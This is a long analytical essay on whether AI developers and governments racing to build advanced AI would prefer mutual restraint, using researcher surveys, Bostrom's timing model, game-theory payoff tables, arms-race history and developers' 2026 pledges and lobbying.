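The belief that restraint would not help is harder to identify, because people often defend it by arguing against stopping alone. According to Yeni Akit, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that senior people at the laboratories see themselves as the good side and believe that things would get worse if they stopped. They may be right that a less careful rival would take their place. However, a fear of stopping alone fits a prisoner's dilemma as well as a deadlock. If every rival stopped too, only a developer outside the agreement could take the lead. People who race for this reason may strongly want mutual restraint.

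Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. According to SMARTmania, he thinks that the companies overestimate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally.

An argument for deadlock has to show that a pause would achieve little even if everybody complied. Altman made one in a February 2023 blog post for OpenAI, writing that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. One reason was that computing power keeps accumulating, so if AGI started later, its capabilities could jump much more suddenly, leaving less time to study the systems and adapt to them. On this view, a pause could even raise the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the related argument that safety research needs more capable systems to work on.

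Both arguments are weaker against some forms of restraint than others. An agreement that also limited chip production would slow the accumulation of computing power, and safety researchers would still get new systems to study under a slower pace, only less often. Altman's support for Amodei's call in 2026 suggests he no longer thinks speed is the safer course, at least at the present stage of development.

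Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the view that the danger is far off. In 2015, Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. If dangerous systems are decades away, researchers would spend a pause today studying the wrong machines, and there will be time to stop later. Someone who believes this prefers racing now but may want restraint once the danger is close. But racing shortens the time before dangerous systems arrive, which weakens the argument.

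That view has also become harder to hold. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when there will be a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the first survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Mother Jones reports that many people who fear a rogue superintelligence used to expect it in perhaps a decade and now expect it within a few years.

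Many researchers still think the decisive step is some way off. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 52.4% said that AI able to match a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks would require a fundamental breakthrough. Such a breakthrough need not take decades, though, and the respondents may disagree about how soon one will come.

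### Do researchers want faster or slower progress?

AI Impacts has asked researchers something close to the question that separates a deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked which worldwide pace of AI development over the following five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption removes the fear of falling behind, so a researcher who would slow down only if rivals did too can still answer "slower".

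The group published the results of its next survey in September 2026, although it had collected the answers in December 2024. The two sets of answers are similar:

| Preferred pace | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 34.7% | 34% |
| Of which much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster | 38.4% | 34% |

The 2024 figures are as printed in Portfolio and add up to 97%. In both years only about a third of respondents wanted slower progress. The share who wanted it much slower nearly doubled, but the share who wanted it somewhat slower fell by about as much.

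In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress belonged to that group, roughly 17% of respondents must have put the risk at 10% or more without wanting slower progress. The figure is approximate because AI Impacts puts many of its questions only to random subsets of respondents. Still, it is direct evidence that people can take the danger seriously without wanting everyone to slow down. Similarly, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, about twice the share who wanted slower progress. Many of these researchers apparently think more safety work is worthwhile but a delay is not.

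However, "slower" is a vague answer. Nobody was asked to choose between the current race and a two-year pause, and someone who would welcome slightly slower progress might reject stopping completely. Someone who wants faster progress could still support shared tests.

More recent polling may show a change. Playtech reports that nearly 40% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted frontier development slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same poll and says more than half favoured either slowing or stopping. Because the sample is small and the wording differs, these results can't establish that opinion has moved since 2024.

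The AI Impacts surveys are much larger, with 2,778 respondents in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, but their response rates were 15% and 10%. Critics suspect that people worried about AI were more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitations did not mention risk. It adds that in 2023, respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. This is a good defence of the risk estimates, but it is less conclusive about the preferred pace, since people who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do.

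Even a perfect survey of researchers would be weak evidence about the people who decide how fast to build AI. AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers at major conferences and in a leading journal. Frontier companies publish less there than they used to, so the survey probably reaches too few of their staff. The heads of those companies also expect much faster progress than the average expert does, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* points out, which could make them more afraid of the technology or more eager to own it.

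A researcher and a chief executive could agree on every probability and still rank the outcomes differently. The survey question was about humanity's future, but a chief executive deciding whether to accept a pause must also consider investors, revenue and the company's chance of winning.

Interviews with people inside the companies give more direct, though still incomplete, evidence about the decision to race. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who it acknowledges are not a representative sample. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that figure absurdly high. He says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. That explains how someone so worried can work at a company that is racing, but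 it does not show whether the company's leaders would accept a pause if all their rivals did.

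## Does valuing speed or victory make a developer prefer racing?

Two developers can agree about how dangerous AI is and still rank the outcomes differently, because they want different things from it. One may want the benefits of AI as soon as possible, whoever builds it, while another may care most about building it before a rival does. A developer that values speed loses something under any agreement to wait, even if every rival complies, so it can easily end up in a deadlock. The effect of wanting to win is less obvious, because an agreement that stops a developer from winning also stops its rival.

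### The argument that delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. But he also dismisses the danger from AI itself, so his example doesn't show whether valuing speed would lead someone who takes that danger seriously to prefer racing.

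The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the risk from superintelligence seriously, and his writing introduced many people to it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. He considers only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence arrived safely, its medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving them about 1,400 more years of life. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit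 would be 33%.

Few people propose never building advanced AI, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait before launching it if safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. It is more than nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%. Slow safety progress can also favour an early launch, because people die during the wait while the risk falls only a little.

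The best wait depends on how people value later years. If they discount the future at 3% a year, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good as life now, it drops to zero.

### From the cost of delay to a deadlock

Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker, but his formula also allows a comparison of mutual racing with mutual restraint. Suppose that mutual racing means launching now and mutual restraint means a joint pause before the launch. With a starting risk of 20% and no discounting, a person alive today can expect this many more years of life:

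| Effect of safety work | Launch now | One-year pause | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by 10% a year | 1,120 | 1,121 | 1,094 |
| Cuts the risk by 50% a year | 1,120 | 1,230 | 1,232 |

A developer that believes the figures in the upper row prefers racing to a five-year pause, even though it accepts a one-in-five chance that racing kills everyone. If it believes those in the lower row, it strongly prefers the pause. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, even a one-year pause reduces average life expectancy by about 25 years.

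These results follow the earlier delay formula, in which a developer prefers racing when it loses more from waiting than it gains in safety. In Bostrom's model, one person in forty dies each year before the launch. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points.

A developer that cared only about speed would prefer even a rival racing alone to a joint pause, because AI would still arrive early. Like the developer described earlier that would gain even by losing, it is not strictly in a deadlock, but it would still refuse the pause.

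### Replies to the argument for speed

The best-known reply is that future people count too. A catastrophe would prevent every later generation from existing, whereas a delay of a few years would take almost nothing from them. If counting them makes a catastrophe 100 times as bad as counting only the living, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, rather than two. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from this wider point of view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

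One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained in the comments that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance and that the rest is "fancy dress-up work". Bostrom answered that voters and governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The reader replied that politicians would still regard human extinction as a catastrophe, even if it were painless. In another comment, under the paper's LessWrong version, the author, apparently Bostrom, says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

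The paper's main conclusions do depend on leaving future people out. But whether developers are in a deadlock depends on what they care about, not on what they ought to care about. If a chief executive opposes a pause because he wants to live to see the cures, an argument about future generations will not change his mind unless he comes to care about them too.

Counting future people doesn't always favour waiting, either. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, could end humanity during a long delay, and a safe superintelligence might prevent them. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI and finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

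Bostrom's model also overstates the harm from a short delay, even to people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, a little under 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. The model uses 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive now will die decades from now, in old age. At the actual death rate, the five-year pause in the upper row of the table is worth roughly 1,190 years instead of 1,094, so it beats launching now. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, some waiting is worthwhile at any starting risk above about 6%, compared with about 19% in the original model. A developer that accepts all of Bostrom's values could therefore get out of the deadlock just by correcting the death rate.

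A short delay may also achieve a lot if it comes at the right moment. Bostrom expects safety researchers to make their fastest progress just after AGI becomes possible, when they can study the real system. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and then at 25% for a year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers it to about 10%. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means hurrying towards AGI and slowing down just before using it widely.

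Someone who follows this advice prefers racing to a pause today but wants a joint pause later. Racing now may make that later pause harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much safety research consists of finding out when a system is too dangerous to build or release, which is of little use to a developer that cannot stop. They add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. A developer should therefore not assume that it can race until AGI is close and then find its rivals ready to stop.

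Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many of them, such as cheating or work moving to less scrupulous countries, are failures of compliance and would not worry a developer that was sure its rivals would comply. Others would remain even if everybody complied. For example, a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, or the body that enforces it could become oppressive. A developer that fears these outcomes would still have a reason to prefer racing even if verification improved.

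According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor lose more from delay, so they should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. By that standard, the wealthy heads of AI companies have less reason to hurry than most of the public. Bostrom notes in passing that some people may have other reasons to hurry, such as glory, profit and influence.

### The wish to win and the fear of losing

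The earlier model of a permanent ban can show what an extreme fear of losing does. Suppose a government fears a rival's victory almost as much as extinction, so that W (winning) = 10, L (losing) = −90 and D (catastrophe) = −100, and that the race is even. The payoffs are then:

| Catastrophe probability | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | −40 | −90 | Prisoner's dilemma |
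| 5% | 4.5 | 0 | −43 | −90.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −6.5 | 0 | −49 | −91.5 | Stag hunt |

The government prefers a ban to mutual racing in every row, including the one where it sees no danger from AI. An even race gives it a 50% chance of losing, which it regards as nearly as bad as extinction, and a ban would remove that chance. The view that "we must beat them" therefore fits a prisoner's dilemma better than a deadlock.

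The government would prefer mutual racing only if it were almost sure to win. It would need a chance of victory above 90% if there were no risk of catastrophe, and above 95% if that risk were 5%.

A developer that is drawn by the prize and not much afraid of losing will tolerate a higher risk of catastrophe before it prefers a ban. If L is −4, mutual racing beats a ban at catastrophe probabilities up to 2.9% when W is 10, and up to 11.5% when W is 30. So the wish to win can produce a deadlock when a developer expects to win, when it would gain more from victory than it would lose from defeat, or when it would gain even by losing. In public argument, though, people talk much more about the horror of losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an Andreessen Horowitz essay that calls Chinese dominance of AI the technology's "single greatest risk". Taken alone, that belief is a reason to want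 a ban that China would have to obey. Andreessen would need another reason to reject such a ban, such as confidence in winning or his horror of delay.

A temporary pause is different because it only postpones the contest. Suppose the same fearful government expects to win 80% of the time if everybody races now, but only 70% of the time after a pause, because its rival would catch up. Losing is worth −90, so each percentage point matters a great deal. If the catastrophe probability is 10%, racing is worth −19. A pause is worth −20, even if it removes all danger of catastrophe and waiting has no other downside. A permanent ban on superintelligence is still worth 0, so this government prefers a ban to racing and racing to a pause. Fear of losing can therefore cause a deadlock over a pause if a leader expects the pause to use up its lead.

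### What American leaders say about racing China

President Trump talked about the race in these terms throughout the autumn of 2026. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down, he said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On September 29, he said he would never stifle AI's growth. According to Mint's *Trump's AI game plan*, he expected "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place.

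Most of these remarks fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as a deadlock. Trump was answering calls for American companies to slow down, and even a leader who wanted both sides to show restraint could refuse to slow down first. If a contest has no second place, losing is very bad, and in the model that makes mutual restraint more attractive.

Trump's remarks about working with China are more informative. The two countries had just agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports that he played the agreement down, saying that America was ahead and asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would probably complain that China might cheat. Trump instead gave America's lead as his reason, which sounds much more like a deadlock.

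On November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he went further and rejected international regulation of AI in any form, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. International rules could bind China as well, so rejecting them is closer to rejecting joint restraint than his refusal to slow American companies was.

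Even so, it is hard to say how much of Trump's position comes from the wish to win. He also called AI "almost completely good", and *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, reports that he dismissed fears of a future threat to humans as "a hoax". He expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and he says America is leading "by a lot". He seems to think the danger is low, to value growth highly and to be confident of winning, and each of these could make him prefer racing.

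His remarks don't show whether he would accept a verified slowdown that bound China equally. Leaders also have reason to sound uninterested before a negotiation, and he did agree to the incident channel. Still, his words are better evidence of deadlock than the usual warnings about China, because he objects to joint measures as well as to slowing down alone.

Trump's government has also tried to hold China back directly. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* describes a new rule that requires data center operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get an American licence before they export advanced chips to customers there. The rule is meant to keep China from using American-designed chips abroad. Such rules don't help to show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, because racing while the rival cannot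 is the best outcome in both games.

Xi Jinping talks about cooperation on AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes his July speech in Shanghai, where he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". But he was asking countries to share open-source AI and help poorer nations use it, which would spread the technology without slowing its development, so his appeal is not evidence that China prefers mutual restraint.

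American company heads disagree with one another. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Both have also called for a slower pace, which is consistent if they dread losing but would welcome restraint on all sides. By contrast, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, have played down the fear of runaway AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Much of the apparent disagreement about China therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

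### Is victory worth what the racers think?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries racing to build AGI overestimate the benefit of winning. The case for racing assumes that the first country with AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate all the others. They reply that domination may require a very long lead. If capability came in numbered levels, for example, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can shorten a lead by stealing a model or copying it through ordinary access, and they can sabotage or attack the data centers of a country that seems about to pull far ahead. If AI began to improve itself fast enough to create a long lead, the leader would be more likely to lose control of its system.

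They then change two payoffs in their table for the pro-racing view. They lower P from 2 to 1 because racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and T from 4 to 3 because victory is worth less. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. But lowering T doesn't affect the objection of a developer in deadlock, which rejects restraint because it prefers mutual racing (P) to mutual restraint (R). Only their argument about the danger is relevant to that preference.

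In the model of a ban, a less decisive victory would reduce both the winner's gain and the loser's loss. If both fall by half for the fearful government, so that W = 5 and L = −45, racing alone is no longer worth it at a 5% risk, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate anyone. The loser might even share in the benefits. With W = 5 and L = 3, a developer prefers mutual racing to a ban at risks up to about 3.8%. People who try to calm the race by saying that second place is not so bad may therefore weaken one of the strongest motives for a treaty.

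A slowdown may also threaten victory less than Trump fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If these rough estimates are right, a leader that values victory has less to lose from slowing down, even without an agreement.

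Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, questions whether going fast serves even selfish interests. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their effort shows that they want to win, but not that chess will win them a prize. She also compares AI developers to cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether each horse holds treasure or soldiers. She argues that the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that speed benefits them, so it is a bad excuse for putting others at risk or for giving up on coordination on the assumption that rivals must be committed to racing.

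Her argument doesn't show that the racers would welcome restraint. A city that is sure its horse is full of treasure will bring it in, even if the city is wrong and even if the other cities guarantee that they will leave their horses outside. But the city's decision depends on what it believes is inside the horse, so it might reconsider if it could look.

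## What do developers' pledges, lobbying and pauses show about their preferences?

Racing is the most visible thing developers do, but it doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or in deadlock, because in both cases they race whatever their rivals do. Their statements are weak evidence too, since developers can easily claim preferences they don't have.

The way rivals react to each other also doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. In Lewis Fry Richardson's model of an arms race, each side's growth in arms depends on its rival's growth in the period before. Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, found that a version of this model can fit both games, but not the stag hunt or chicken (a game in which mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides). A company that brings forward its next AI model after a rival's release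 could therefore be in either a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock.

### Choices in a race with known payoffs

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han helps check what behaviour can reveal about preferences, because the researchers set the payoffs themselves. For players with fixed strategies, the race was a deadlock when the maximum setback risk was 10% and a stag hunt when it was 60% or 90%, yet most choices in all three groups were Unsafe.

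Neither of the two analyses the researchers had planned in advance produced a clear result. The 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe almost equally often. Before the race, the researchers also measured attitudes to risk by having each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

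The course of the race was a better guide to participants' choices. Among participants who had just played Safe and were level with their rival, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. Participants who were behind tended to play Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, and those who opened with Unsafe were more likely to choose it later. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned analyses had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The groups also differed in nationality. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, about 69% of participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The analysis adjusts for nationality, but small differences between the groups are weak evidence.

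A rival's latest move was the best predictor of what participants in the experiment did, even though it doesn't change the payoffs from mutual safety or mutual racing. So when an AI developer speeds up in response to a competitor, outsiders can tell that it is watching the competitor, but not whether it would accept a deal for mutual safety.

Behaviour can even suggest the opposite of what a player wants. In the experiment, only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so coming second was attractive when the maximum risk was 90%. Against a rival that always played Unsafe, a player could do this by opening with Safe and then copying the rival's previous move. It would stay half a step behind, never face the setback, and earn about 17 points on average, compared with about 7 if it had played Unsafe from the start. An observer of a nine-round race would count eight Unsafe choices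 and might think the player was desperate to win, even though it was trying to come second.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond quite differently to risk, to the rival's moves and to their own position. Some could recall the rules but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Supplying correct arithmetic or changing the answer format could change the models' later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. These results are exploratory and apply only to the models tested, but in general a choice is evidence of a preference only if the player understands the alternatives. The human participants at least had to pass a comprehension test.

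At the end of their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants why they had chosen Safe or Unsafe and whether the opponent's choices had affected theirs. They didn't ask whether participants would have signed a binding agreement for both to play Safe, though the answer would have distinguished a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock. If both players would otherwise have played Unsafe throughout, one who cared only about average winnings should have refused the agreement at a maximum risk of 10% and signed it at 60% or 90%. A cautious player might have signed even at 10%, to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, but signing would still have reflected that player's preference for mutual safety.

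### Actions that would separate the two games

Developers sometimes face a choice like this when somebody proposes a rule that would bind all of them. No developer would have to hold back alone under the rule, so each only has to compare mutual restraint (R) with mutual racing (P). With the payoffs from the first two tables, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma gets 2 with the rule and 1 without it, so it should campaign for the rule. In deadlock these payoffs are reversed, so a developer should campaign against it.

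The same comparison applies to a conditional commitment, in which a developer promises to hold back if named rivals do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise is worth making. If the rivals refuse, everyone goes on racing and the developer has lost nothing. If they accept and keep their word, its payoff rises from 1 to 2. In deadlock, the developer would not want its rivals to accept, because it prefers everyone racing to everyone holding back.

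A developer in a dilemma should also welcome verification, because a small breach of an agreement can be enough to win. In the experimental race, a player whose opponent always plays Safe can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe in the first round and Safe from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected score to about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. Anyone who wants mutual safety therefore needs to be able to detect such a move. A developer in deadlock has no use for checks on an agreement it doesn't want, and it may dislike them because they would take away a respectable reason for refusing.

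A developer in a stag hunt would also support common rules, conditional commitments and verification. This support is evidence that a developer prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, but it doesn't show that the developer would resist the temptation to cheat.

A developer in deadlock may also offer to hold back without meaning it. Suppose the offer earns it goodwill worth 0.2, whatever its rivals reply. If they accept and it has to keep its promise, it loses 1, the difference between its payoffs from mutual racing (P) and mutual restraint (R). It then gains on average from an insincere offer if the chance of acceptance is below 20%. An offer is therefore weak evidence that a developer prefers mutual restraint when its rivals are almost certain to refuse, and much better evidence when they might well accept.

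### Governments that negotiated without wanting agreement

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, studied the same difficulty in nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war. They examined how far states with different patterns of preferences could slow a race by acting alone, by tacit bargaining or by negotiation. They classified each state's preferences separately, so their method allows for a state with prisoner's dilemma preferences facing a rival with deadlock preferences.

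Downs and colleagues considered four sources of uncertainty: strategic misrepresentation, in which a state misleads others about its aims or actions to gain an advantage; poor intelligence about a rival; difficulty in interpreting a rival's actions; and a government's limited control over its own side. AI developers could face all four. A company may exaggerate its wish for restraint, and its rivals cannot see most of its research. If it releases a model late, they may not know whether it was being careful or a training run failed. Its chief executive may call for slower progress while its lobbyists oppose a bill that would slow it.

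The disarmament talks of the mid-1950s show how negotiations can mislead observers about what a government wants. By May 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but the talks failed. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) used declassified American documents to argue that the United States had not favoured an agreement at the time, so the game was a deadlock. Without those documents, an observer could easily have concluded that both governments wanted a deal and that distrust prevented it. One of the documents, a memorandum on arms control that the Secretary of Defense sent to the president in June 1955, became public in full only in July 1989.

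This precedent suggests that it will be hard to infer AI companies' preferences from their public conduct. The American government took part in detailed negotiations, which is more than most AI developers have done, and outsiders still needed its private papers to find out what it wanted.

Some governments have meant their offers to limit arms. George Downs, in the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*, writes that leaders often promise publicly not to build without limit. During the naval race between the United States and Japan from 1916 to 1922, President Woodrow Wilson stressed that the United States would stop building as soon as there was an agreement to limit arms. The two countries and Britain reached one, the Washington naval treaty, in 1922. Germany's earlier challenge to Britain at sea left much less room for a bargain. Beginning in 1898, its naval leaders planned to start three large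 warships a year for twenty years, to build a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. A fixed schedule doesn't prove deadlock, since a government can abandon it in return for concessions. But Wilson told his rivals what would make the United States stop, and the treaty gave it a chance to show whether it would.

A developer that wants mutual restraint may also fail these tests. Oye points out that it may be easier to win support at home for a fixed policy than for one that changes with a rival's behaviour. Arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival's actions justify it. An AI company that has promised investors a new model and reserved the computing power to train it may find it similarly awkward to make commitments that depend on what its rivals do. Verification can also be unwelcome for reasons unrelated to deadlock. Evangelista notes that the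 US Navy resisted intrusive checks meant to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones. An AI company might similarly fear that inspectors would pass its trade secrets to competitors.

For both reasons, it can be misleading to treat a government or a company as if it had a single set of preferences. Evangelista criticises theories of cooperation that ignore domestic pressure for arms, and he stresses the links between internal coalitions and how a state bargains. If a company's safety staff want a slower pace and its sales staff don't, its public position may depend on which group had more influence at the time.

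### Pledges and lobbying in 2026

AI developers and their leaders took positions on several kinds of restraint in 2026, and some of these positions are much better evidence of their preferences than others. In February, Anthropic revised its scaling policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Such a policy binds only the company that writes it, and developers rank restraining themselves alone as the worst outcome in both a prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. A company that loosens its own rules because its competitors have not adopted similar ones may therefore still accept rules that bind everyone.

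The September calls for a slower pace were about the whole industry. Amodei made his in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed. Companies also endorsed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. If we take their statements at face value, Amodei and Altman want everyone to slow down, which would affect their own main business. One would expect this preference in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

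Such statements are stronger evidence of a developer's preferences when others are more likely to agree to them. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, and Zuckerberg said that the industry did not need one. A developer in deadlock could therefore have joined the call for a slower pace with little risk of having to slow down. Altman's agreement made insincerity slightly riskier, because each of the two men can now hold the other to his words. The evidence would be stronger if each company named the rivals whose restraint it required, said how much it would slow down in return, and agreed on how outsiders would check compliance.

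Publicity is another possible motive. A company that calls for caution may please regulators and reassure worried employees before it has delayed anything. But warnings can also frighten customers and give legislators reasons to act. Publicity probably doesn't explain everything the heads of these companies have said about the danger, some of which has been very blunt. It could more easily explain why they express support for restraint in general but say less about its details.

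OpenAI's call for mandatory regulation seems closer to what a developer in a prisoner's dilemma should want, because a law would bind its competitors too. But if the law required only safety tests, OpenAI's support would be evidence that it prefers tests for every developer to tests for none, and wouldn't show whether it wants development to slow down.

A law that applies to everyone may also burden some companies more than others. Suppose a large developer in deadlock over pace gets a payoff of 2 from the present race. A testing law would reduce that payoff by only 0.3, because the developer already employs people who can run the tests. The law would also hold back smaller competitors, which is worth 0.5 to the developer. Its payoff would rise to 2.2, so it would support the law even though it was no more willing to slow down than before.

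Governments have supported limits on weapons for similar reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. It argues that policymakers have often pursued several at once, and its main example is the Nixon administration's negotiation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. An AI company can likewise want both safer systems and fewer competitors. Outsiders could learn more about its preferences from its position on a rule that would delay its own next model at least as much as anyone else's.

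The White House accord of September 29 concerned audits, and companies whose leaders disagree about the danger signed it. A developer might sign because it thinks shared audits are better than none, but it might also hope a mild agreement will head off a stricter law. Meta signed the accord and appears to accept a light form of joint restraint, but its head, Zuckerberg, opposes a heavier one because he sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Meta's position is much like that of the invented developer that was in a dilemma over tests and in deadlock over a pause.

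Zuckerberg's view of a slowdown is the clearest sign of deadlock in what the heads of the American companies have said about the pace of AI development. His view concerned an industry-wide slowdown, which would include Meta's competitors, so it was more than a refusal to slow down while others went ahead. But he could think a slowdown unnecessary without being determined to block it. He might also have been thinking only of American companies, and might see a slowdown that included China differently. Asking him directly about a verified slowdown that covered every serious competitor would remove most of this doubt.

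The industry's lobbying against American state laws is harder to interpret. A state law can bind many developers at once, so a company that opposes one may be refusing mutual restraint, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might also object that the law wouldn't cover its foreign competitors, or that fifty different sets of rules would take effort to follow without making anyone safer. If that is its real objection, it should support a national or international rule at least as strict. A company that prefers racing would be more likely to oppose that rule too, or to support a weak national law whose main effect was to cancel the state laws. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules should likewise be judged by comparing the rules it proposes with those it wants to replace.

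A trade association may lobby for the position that its most reluctant members will accept, so its campaign is only weak evidence of what any particular member prefers. A company that neither disagrees in public nor leaves may share the association's position, or it may care more about other things the association does for it.

### Pauses that companies made alone

In 2026, after safety incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work without waiting for their rivals to do the same, which neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a deadlock predicts.

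A third kind of situation, which Oye calls harmony, fits better. In harmony, a party would rather cooperate alone than defect alone, so it has no reason to cheat. Oye advises suspecting deadlock when one sees conflict, and by the same reasoning one might suspect harmony when one sees cooperation. The companies may have paused because pausing was in their own interest, whatever anyone else did.

The experimental race becomes a game of this kind when the maximum risk exceeds about 92%, because a player then does better to play Safe throughout even if the opponent always plays Unsafe. The setback falls only on the player who took the risk. Some dangers of AI development are similar, such as damage to a company's own systems, lawsuits over harm those systems cause and the loss of customers' trust. A company can reduce these dangers by stopping alone, but it can do much less about a catastrophe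 that a rival's system might cause.

Even so, a lone pause can be better evidence than a pledge. It suggests that the company preferred pausing alone to racing with its rivals. If it would have liked a joint pause at least as much as pausing alone, it preferred mutual restraint to mutual racing, and so was not in deadlock over a pause of that kind and length.

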